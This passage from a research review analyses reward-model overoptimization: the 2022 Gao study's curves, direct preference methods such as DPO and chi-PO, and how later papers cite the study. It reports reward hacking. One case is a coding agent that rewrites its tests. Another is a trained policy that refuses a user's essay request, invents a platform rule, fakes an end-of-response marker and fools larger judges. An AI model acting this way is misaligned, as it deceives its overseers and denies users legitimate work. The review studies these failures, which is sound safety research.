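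Response length explains part of what the small models learned. When Rafailov and colleagues predicted the implicit reward from length alone, the predictions were much more accurate for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the other two. They were also more accurate for policies that had stayed close to their starting point. However, adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent overoptimization in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and may have made it worse.

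The paper has no error bars because the researchers ran each setting once. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, so small differences between runs may be noise. The hump is better supported because it appears across many settings. The researchers also saw it with DPO and SLiC when they used a different model (Gemma 2 2B) and Anthropic's dialogue data.

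### What the fitted curve supports

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the PPO formula, d(α − β log d), to the win rates. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but they report that a quadratic in d had a similar error.

The second comparison matters more because the best-of-n formula, αd − βd², is itself a quadratic in d. The data therefore don't favor the 2022 paper's formula for reinforcement learning over its formula for best-of-n. The quadratic in the KL divergence fits poorly because, written in terms of d, it contains only d² and d⁴, so it starts flat and can't match a win rate that rises quickly. This poor fit supports measuring distance by d but provides little evidence about the logarithm.

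A rough calculation shows why the two better curves are hard to separate. A quadratic with a constant term, fitted to the invented PPO curve from earlier (α = 0.5, β = 0.2) at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, has a typical error of about 6% of the curve's range. If the hump spans 30 percentage points of win rate, that is 1.7 points. Adding this to sampling noise of 3.1 points would raise the total error only to about 3.5 points, and variation between training runs could easily hide the difference.

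Fitting the power law d(α − βd^γ) would be more informative than comparing two fixed shapes. Rafailov and colleagues also did not report predictions of held-out points.

### Fitting win rates with a curve that starts at zero

The PPO formula gives zero at d = 0, which suits the shifted gold scores of the 2022 study. But the win rate at d = 0 is the initial policy's, which is well above zero for any competent summarizer. The researchers don't explain how they dealt with this in the main text or appendix of the 2024 paper, and they don't mention subtracting the initial win rate or adding a constant to the formula.

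The choice affects the coefficients a great deal. Suppose the initial policy wins 30% of comparisons and the true win rate is 0.30 + d(0.10 − 0.04 log d). Fitting this at d = 1 to 10 with and without a constant gives:

| Fit | α | β | KL divergence at the peak | Win rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a constant | 0.10 | 0.04 | 20 nats | 48% |
| Without a constant | 0.27 | 0.10 | 26 nats | 52% |

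Without the constant, both coefficients are more than twice their true values, and the curve is 13 points too low at d = 1. The curve is still hump-shaped, so a reader could easily miss the problem in a plot. The missing detail also affects the error comparison, because an ordinary quadratic has a constant term, and the comparison was unfair if only one of the rival curves had one.

Anyone repeating the fit should measure the initial policy's win rate on the same prompts and subtract it, or include a free constant in every formula they compare. Converting win rates to log odds first would also help, because the formula can otherwise give values below 0% or above 100%.

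### Many policies with the same loss

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the loss. A dataset contains a tiny fraction of all possible responses, and the loss depends only on the margins between the responses in it. Many policies can therefore reach the same minimum, including some that mostly produce responses that are not in the data.

Their smallest example has one prompt and three responses. One labeler preferred y₁ to y₂, another preferred y₂ to y₁, and nobody saw y₃. With DPO, the two labels pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the average loss is lowest when the margin is zero. If the initial policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, this happens whenever the trained policy does so too. With λ = 1, the losses are:

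| Probability of y₁ | Probability of y₂ | Probability of y₃ | Average DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.69 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.71 |

The third policy writes the unseen response, y₃, 99% of the time and still reaches the minimum loss. The last policy never writes y₃ but has a higher loss. If y₃ is gibberish, training can end anywhere between a good policy and a useless one with the same loss.

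The problem doesn't depend on conflicting labels, which the paper offers as a way to meet the conditions of its proof. Dividing the probabilities of all the seen responses to a prompt by the same number leaves every margin unchanged. For example, suppose the only label is that y₁ beats y₂. With IPO and λ = 1, probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 give a loss of zero, and so do 0.0073 and 0.0027, with the other 99% on an unseen response, y₃.

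The researchers also tested this with a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step of a short sequence. They trained it on three demonstrations and a single preference pair. Training with DPO, IPO and SLiC shifted much of the network's probability to sequences absent from its training data, and the sequences in the pair often became less likely. Results were noisy and varied between DPO runs, as one would expect if the loss has many minima.

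A drop in the probability of preferred responses isn't always a bad sign, though. Researchers had already noticed that direct methods often cause one. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against this drop and found the same rise and fall, so win rates improved during part of it. The initial policy had learned to imitate similar responses, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely.

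The argument shows that bad minima exist, but not that training a large model leads to them. It also doesn't predict where the peak falls, and it can't explain why IPO held up better than DPO, since IPO's loss has as many minima.

Changing the loss would directly test the many-minima account. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) lists a variant, Cal-DPO, which adds a target for each response's own log ratio, 1/(2λ) for the preferred response and −1/(2λ) for the rejected one. In the three-response example, the conflicting targets cancel, so the only minimum keeps y₁ and y₂ at their initial probabilities and the unseen response can't gain probability. If the account is right, Cal-DPO should overoptimize less than DPO in the Pythia experiment.

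### Replacing KL with a stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, agree that poor coverage of possible responses is the underlying problem, but blame the KL penalty. They argue that a better algorithm could avoid much of the damage with the same data.

The χPO method changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z is the ratio of a response's current probability to its initial one. This adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. If a response becomes 100 times more likely, log z is 4.6 and z + log z is 104.6.

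The added penalty reduces how much a wrong reward can change the policy. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and λ = 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty alone can make a response up to about 485 million times more likely. With the added penalty, the limit is roughly 21 times.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with four responses. The numbers below are for a dataset of ten pairs. It happens to contain neither the excellent response nor the bad one, so the data can't show which is which, and the learned reward has them the wrong way round:

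| Response | True reward | Learned reward | Initial policy | DPO, λ = 0.1 | χPO, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 72% |
| Excellent | 1 | 0 | 5% | about 0% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 94% | 26% |
| Useless | 0 | 0 | 40% | about 0% | 2% |
| Average true reward | | | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO lowers the probability of every response that could be in the data and puts nearly all the probability on the bad one. But using the same λ for both methods favors χPO, because its λ multiplies two penalties. DPO does best here with λ near 0.55, where its average true reward is 0.34, just short of χPO's. The gap becomes important with more data. Huang and colleagues prove that χPO then approaches the safe response's reward much faster, and that no choice of λ fixes DPO in a more elaborate version of the example. They also prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning loss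 to DPO, another proposed remedy, isn't enough in general.

They tested both methods on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and three seeds. GPT-4o judged the win rates:

| λ | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

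With λ = 0.005, DPO collapsed and χPO hardly changed. The two methods' best results, in the first row, are too close to tell apart, given standard errors of 2.1 and 1.3 points. So in this experiment χPO made the choice of λ and stopping point much less risky, but it didn't clearly improve the best result. χPO also lost eight points between the second and fourth epochs at λ = 0.05, so its proven robustness does not rule out a decline in practice. *SquareχPO* (2025) extends the method to noisy and private preference labels.

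### A penalty that fails away from the start

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, propose a different cause. When the margin is small, the shared loss is approximately a term that widens the margin plus a term that grows with the square of the margin. The squared term acts like a KL penalty only if the pairs come from the current policy. In a direct method they come from the initial policy, so as training moves the policy away, the squared term stops limiting the KL divergence and can even push probability toward responses outside the data.

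IS-DPO, a proposed remedy for overoptimization, multiplies each pair's loss by the ratio of the pair's current probability to its initial probability, up to a cap. If both responses in a pair have become ten times less likely, the pair's loss is multiplied by 1/100.

Nguyen and colleagues brought back the gold reward model to test this, using it both to label the Reddit pairs and to judge the final summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With λ = 0.01, every earlier method they tried except χPO overoptimized. The methods that declined peaked after 30 to 40% of the data, somewhat later than the Pythia runs, which peaked after a quarter of an epoch. IS-DPO kept improving or stayed level over two epochs, and its KL divergence stopped rising at about 30 nats.

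The researchers compare this to early stopping. As the policy moves away from the data, the weights shrink toward zero and the policy stops learning. The good result is only partial evidence for their account of the KL penalty, because any method that stops updating at the right time would also avoid the decline.

On Anthropic's dialogue data, with λ = 0.05 and one epoch, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's responses to those in the dataset in 74.0% of comparisons, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, χPO scored highest at 6.9%, followed by IS-DPO at 6.3% and DPO at 5.8%. At this ordinary setting, χPO's protection against overoptimization can somewhat reduce response quality, and the ranking of the methods depends on the test.

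*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the KL penalty but adjusts its strength. Its method, ε-DPO, reached a higher peak performance than DPO, which is more useful than a slower decline after the peak.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite evidence that doesn't fit a simple coverage explanation. In 2024 experiments by Yunhao Tang and others, methods that sampled fresh responses during training also overoptimized, though less than methods that used a fixed dataset. Differences in data coverage and quality did not convincingly explain the gap. The damage may still occur on unseen responses, but collecting a broader set of pairs before training might not be enough to prevent it.

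## How citing papers state the conclusions, and how to check them

Researchers cite the 2022 study for many claims, some of which go beyond what Gao and colleagues measured. Most of the errors come from omitting a detail, such as the model that supplied the "true" score, the optimization method, or a caveat from the paper.

### Twelve texts that cite the study

Twelve texts from 2023 to 2026 show the range of claims. This report has already mentioned seven of them: the AlpacaFarm paper, Coste and colleagues on ensembles, Rafailov and colleagues on direct preference methods, Hahami and colleagues on reward uncertainty, Wang, Du and colleagues on shared pretraining, and two textbooks.

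The other five are new here. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) and Wang, Tian and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) are surveys. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is a paper on human override of AI systems. Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the gold-model design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Lambert, who also wrote the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents the study to students in *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course.

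Nine of the twelve papers date from 2025 or later. Some of the twelve are well-known reuses of the study and the rest came from four literature searches, so they are not a random sample. One search was about the KL penalty, so claims about that penalty are probably overrepresented. The sample has no system card or technical report for a commercial model. The closest it has is the paper by Liu and colleagues, who worked at Meta and Yale.

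The texts use the study in different ways:

| What the text uses | Number | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| The experimental setup | 2 | Coste and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| A fitted formula | 1 | Rafailov and colleagues |
| Only the general effect | 9 | The other nine |

Wang, Du and colleagues also ran an experiment with gold reward models, but they cite the study for the effect, not the design. Counting them under the setup would make the split three, one and eight. The study is named after its formulas, but these texts use them least, and the only paper that fits a formula applies it to win rates.

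### Thirteen claims compared with the measurements

In the next table, "supported" means that Gao and colleagues measured what the text claims. "Stretched" means the claim is broader or more certain than their evidence, and "contrary" means the evidence points the other way. An asterisk marks a claim that appears near a citation of the study but has no citation of its own.

| Claim | Texts | What the evidence shows | Verdict |
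|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and gold scores diverge under strong optimization | Hahami and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; *Deep Reinforcement Learning* | The gold score rose and then fell with both best-of-n and PPO | Supported |
| Reward hacking and overoptimization are the same thing | *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* | The authors call overoptimization a special case | Stretched |
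| The gap between the scores follows predictable formulas | Wang, Tian and colleagues | The formulas describe the gold score only | Stretched |
| Decline is guaranteed | Wang, Tian and colleagues | Results come from one environment and two methods | Stretched |
| A KL penalty can't prevent reward hacking | Rafailov and colleagues | It gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence | Stretched |
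| A stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence* | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | The gap between proxy and gold scores was wider | Contrary |
| The problem persists regardless of proxy size and data | Coste and colleagues | Larger proxies and more data reduced it | Stretched |
| Larger proxies reduce the problem | Coste and colleagues; Lambert | Larger proxies gave later and higher peaks | Supported |
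| Larger policies reduce the problem* | *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Two policy sizes had almost the same gap and peak | Contrary |
| "Ground truth" falls, where a gold reward model defines it | *The Veto Variable* | The gold score fell | Supported |
| The model's actual quality falls | Wang, Tian and colleagues | Nobody collected human judgments of the optimized policies | Stretched |
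| PPO uses more KL divergence than best-of-n | Lambert; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback** | PPO moved much further from its start | Supported |
| The study coined the term | Rafailov and colleagues | Other researchers had already used it | Contrary |

Of the 13 claims in this sample, four are supported by the study, six overstate its findings and three contradict it. Two of those three don't cite the study, and the other is about the history of a word, so no text in the sample cites the study for the opposite of what its experiments found.

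### Whether decline is certain

Wang, Tian and colleagues write that the result "proves Goodhart's law" and call the decline a "structural guarantee". This reading is based on the PPO formula, whose curve always turns down eventually if β is positive. They also point to the same pattern in direct preference methods, so they aren't relying on one experiment.

An imperfect proxy alone doesn't guarantee that the gold score will fall. The preprint's own lemma gives a counterexample, in which independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy never makes the gold score fall. The gold score did fall with the learned proxies used in the experiments, but the formula summarizes only runs of limited length.

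The survey's claim about the gap is closer to the evidence. If the proxy score were exactly proportional to d, say κd, the gap under PPO would also have a formula:

$$\kappa d - d(\alpha - \beta \log d) = d(\kappa - \alpha + \beta \log d)$$

The study has no satisfactory formula for the proxy score, so a citation should say that the gold score follows a simple formula and that the gap between the two scores grows. Wang, Du and colleagues write more loosely that the two rewards diverge "in predictable ways", which is fair if it refers to the gold score.

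*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* treats "reward hacking" and "reward overoptimization" as two names for one problem. The two differ little when a policy trains against a learned reward model, but they can differ in other settings. Wang, Tian and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass. This is reward hacking, but no response has been scored wrongly by a reward model, and the 2022 curves can't be used to estimate when it would start.

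### Whether a KL penalty works

Rafailov and colleagues cite the study when they write that the KL penalty alone "has proven inadequate to prevent reward hacking". They have good grounds, since Gao and colleagues head one of their own findings "KL penalty ineffectiveness".

Whether the penalty "works" depends on the comparison. Suppose that three PPO runs follow the invented curve from earlier, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, and that a stronger penalty makes a run settle sooner:

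| KL penalty | KL divergence at the end | Gold score at the end | Gold score of an unpenalized run stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 nats | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Moderate | 20 nats | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Strong | 4 nats | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A moderate penalty more than doubled the gold score when finished runs are compared, but it made no difference when runs are compared at equal KL divergence. The 2022 result uses the second comparison, and it is compatible with a penalty that prevents the fall in gold score by keeping the policy from moving far enough for the fall to occur. Coste and colleagues saw something similar to the last row when they used a strong penalty, which removed the fall but left a lower gold score.

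"Inadequate" is therefore accurate if it means that the penalty doesn't make the proxy more reliable, but too strong if it means that no penalty can stop the gold score from falling. It also leaves out the authors' warning that the result may depend on hyperparameters. In the forum post, they limited the finding to "our setting".

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is outside the sample, has the best short account of what the penalty does. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge", because keeping the policy near its start limits the damage from a bad proxy without correcting the proxy. The paper also notes that recent large-scale training has succeeded without the penalty. Those examples trained reasoning models, and at least one used rule-based rewards. An answer checker doesn't have the kind of learned errors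 that the 2022 study measured, so success without a penalty there is weak evidence about learned reward models.

Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not prevent reward hacking in their experiment, and they describe this as consistent with the 2022 study. It is consistent with that study's finding that a penalty brings no special benefit. But if a penalty acts like early stopping, a strong enough one should stop the policy before true reward falls. The penalty in their experiment could therefore have failed only because its coefficient, λ, was too small.

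The one sentence on the penalty that conflicts with the data is in Lambert's textbook, which states that a higher penalty "will reduce over-optimization at a given KL distance", though reaching that distance may take more steps. The penalty produced no measurable gain in gold score in the 2022 runs, although the claim is reasonable in theory because some of a penalized run's extra proxy score could be real improvement. The sentence would fit the study if it compared runs after the same number of training steps, since a penalized policy has usually moved less by then.

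### Whether larger models solve the problem

Coste and colleagues write in their abstract that overoptimization persists "regardless of the size of the proxy reward model and training data used", but in their introduction they write that a larger proxy reduces it. Both can be true if the abstract means that the problem was still present at the sizes tested, and their background section combines the two claims in one sentence. But a reader who sees only the abstract could easily conclude that size makes no difference. The wording "at every size tested, but less with larger proxies" would have prevented this.

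The experiment by Liu and colleagues supports both halves of that statement with different models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 0 to 9. They used these scores to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They then trained three policies, a Llama and two Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the smaller judges using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

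With judges that gave a score directly, most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from the judge they trained against. The gold judge's scores rose and then fell for every policy. Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. The gold judge had 120 billion parameters, so the problem of a proxy approaching the gold model in size affects this experiment less than the 2022 one.

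The textbook also lists bigger policies among the ways to reduce overoptimization, because they can raise the reward while moving a smaller KL distance. The 2022 study supports only part of this. Its larger policy moved less in the same number of steps, but it overoptimized no less at a given KL divergence.

The textbook's advice to use larger policies has better support from Rafailov and colleagues' work on direct preference methods, where larger Pythia models were less prone to overoptimization, although the policy in those methods is also the reward model. A text that gives this advice should cite their result and say which kind of training it concerns.

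### Whether gold scores stand for human judgment

*The Veto Variable* has the most careful citation in the sample. It reports that "ground-truth performance" eventually falls, then explains in the same sentence that the ground truth was a fixed gold reward model and that this limits any conclusion about deployed systems. Hahami and colleagues are nearly as clear, writing that the gold score models how a human would score the response.

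*The Veto Variable* goes further in its next sentence, calling the effect the mechanism by which "aligned" behavior becomes "misaligned". Gao and colleagues measured scores for assistant responses but didn't test whether a policy's aims or general behavior changed.

Wang, Tian and colleagues omit the limitation and write that too much training lowers the model's "actual quality". This is probably true, because Stiennon and colleagues and the AlpacaFarm researchers both saw human preference rise and then fall, so those are the papers to cite for it. Rafailov and colleagues handle this well by citing the 2022 study for controlled experiments and another work for user studies.

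The textbook has the reverse problem. It states that too much optimization makes a language model less useful, but the sentence cites only a 2018 paper on overfitting in deep reinforcement learning. A few lines later, the textbook explains that overfitting and overoptimization are different. The human evaluations by Stiennon and colleagues would have been a better source.

Liu and colleagues show why the difference between a gold score and human judgment matters. In another part of their experiment, the smaller judges learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before giving a score. Policies trained against these judges kept improving according to the gold judge. From the curves alone, a reader would conclude that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

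The researchers then read the responses. One user had asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The policy, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, refused and claimed that platform rules forbade it. It then wrote a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal, and made up a rule against such essays. The researchers checked 100 responses and found the same strategy in all of them.

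The gold judge kept giving such responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which is used as a judge in the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The same policy scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative writing part, compared with 92.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 85.2% for Google's Gemini 2.5.

The smaller judges' agreement with the gold judge gave no warning of any of this:

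| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect) | Gold score as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, scores directly | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14 billion, scores directly with a written rubric | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasons without imitating the gold judge | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasons like the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising, through deceptive responses |
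| 8 billion, reasons like the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising, through deceptive responses |

The judges in the second and last rows have almost the same agreement but led to very different curves. This also counts against the idea that a reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses determines how much optimization it can withstand.

Papers that apply the 2022 curves to current models should repeat the preprint's warning about policies that manipulate the proxy. A policy of 8 billion parameters has now learned responses that fool much larger judges, although the experiment doesn't show whether it does so deliberately.

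### Whether KL divergence can compare methods

None of the twelve texts states outright that KL divergence measures optimization equally well for every method. Lambert tells students that reinforcement learning used about ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-n, which fairly describes the plots. He also calls the two curves the "same shape". Both rise and then fall, but Gao and colleagues needed a different formula for each.

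Coste and colleagues write that KL divergence measures "the degree of optimization", and they use it for both best-of-n and PPO. That wording could lead readers to compare KL values across the two methods, but they plot the methods separately and note in a caption that the scales differ. Using KL to measure optimization within one method is consistent with the 2022 study, which found clean trends within each method.

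Readers should be more careful when a paper plots several methods on the same KL divergence axis and ranks them by where they peak. Rafailov and colleagues safely compare the general pattern of decline in direct methods and RLHF. But Gao and colleagues warn against concluding that one method is more robust because it peaks at a larger KL divergence.

A related mistake comes from confusing λ with the KL distance. The textbook suggests that direct methods let developers use fixed KL distances. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, developers could fix λ, but the resulting KL distance depended on the method and model size. In runs with a small λ, it kept growing during training.

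### Whether the study coined the term

Rafailov and colleagues write that Gao and colleagues "coined the term 'reward over-optimization'". A reader could reasonably conclude the same from the 2022 paper's introduction, which describes the effect and then adds "a phenomenon we refer to as *overoptimization*". One could also argue that earlier authors used the word in passing and that the 2022 title made it the name of a research topic.

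Stiennon and colleagues had already used the term "over-optimization" in 2020, and the InstructGPT paper used "overoptimization of the reward model" months before the study appeared. The study can't be credited with the exact phrase either, because "reward model overoptimization" in its title is almost the InstructGPT wording. The abstract describes the effect as "frequently observed, but not carefully measured", so the authors claimed to have measured the effect, not discovered it.

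The first half of the same sentence by Rafailov and colleagues, which credits the study with the first extensive characterization of the effect, is much better. Coste and colleagues similarly call it the only systematic study and describe the earlier evidence as anecdotal. That is a little unfair to Stiennon and colleagues, who ran a deliberate experiment with human judges. But their experiment covered only one reward model, so the 2022 study was the first to show how the curve changes with the reward model's size and data.

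The study may still have made the word popular, but twelve texts that all cite it aren't enough to tell. Checking would require counting how often papers used the word before and after October 2022, including papers that don't cite the study.

### How to cite the study accurately

An accurate citation needs four details, which usually fit into one sentence:

1. **The setting.** The policies and proxies were GPT-3 models on InstructGPT prompts, and a 6-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human judges.
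2. **The optimizer.** Say whether the result comes from best-of-n, PPO or both. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.
3. **The measure.** Write "gold score" instead of "quality" or "performance", and say whether the comparison is at equal KL divergence, equal proxy score or equal training steps.
4. **The authors' caveat.** Include the warning that belongs to the particular result, and name the version if only one contains it.

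For the claims that most often go wrong, these wordings stay within the evidence:

| Topic | Accurate wording | Where to check it in the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| The general effect | As best-of-n or PPO optimized a policy against a learned proxy, the score from a larger gold reward model rose and then fell. | Sections 2.1 and 3.2 |
| KL penalty | With PPO at mostly default settings, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The authors warn that this may depend on hyperparameters. | Section 3.6 |
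| Proxy size | Among proxies from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, larger ones reached a later and higher peak. | Section 3.2 |
| Policy size | Two policies of different sizes overoptimized by about the same amount. | Sections 3.4 and 4.4 |
| Comparing methods | PPO used more KL divergence than best-of-n, and the authors advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. | Sections 3.5 and 4.1 |
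| Human preferences | The study simulates human judges. Cite Stiennon and colleagues or AlpacaFarm for human evaluations. | Section 4.5 |
| Priority | The study was the first to measure how overoptimization changes with reward model size and data. | Abstract and section 5 |

For the claim about proxy size, also cite the ICML version, which alone has the lower-bound warning.

Numbers should also come from the study itself, because later papers can misstate them. For example, Coste and colleagues say the 2022 gold model has 6.9 billion parameters, while Gao and colleagues say in the original paper that it has 6 billion.
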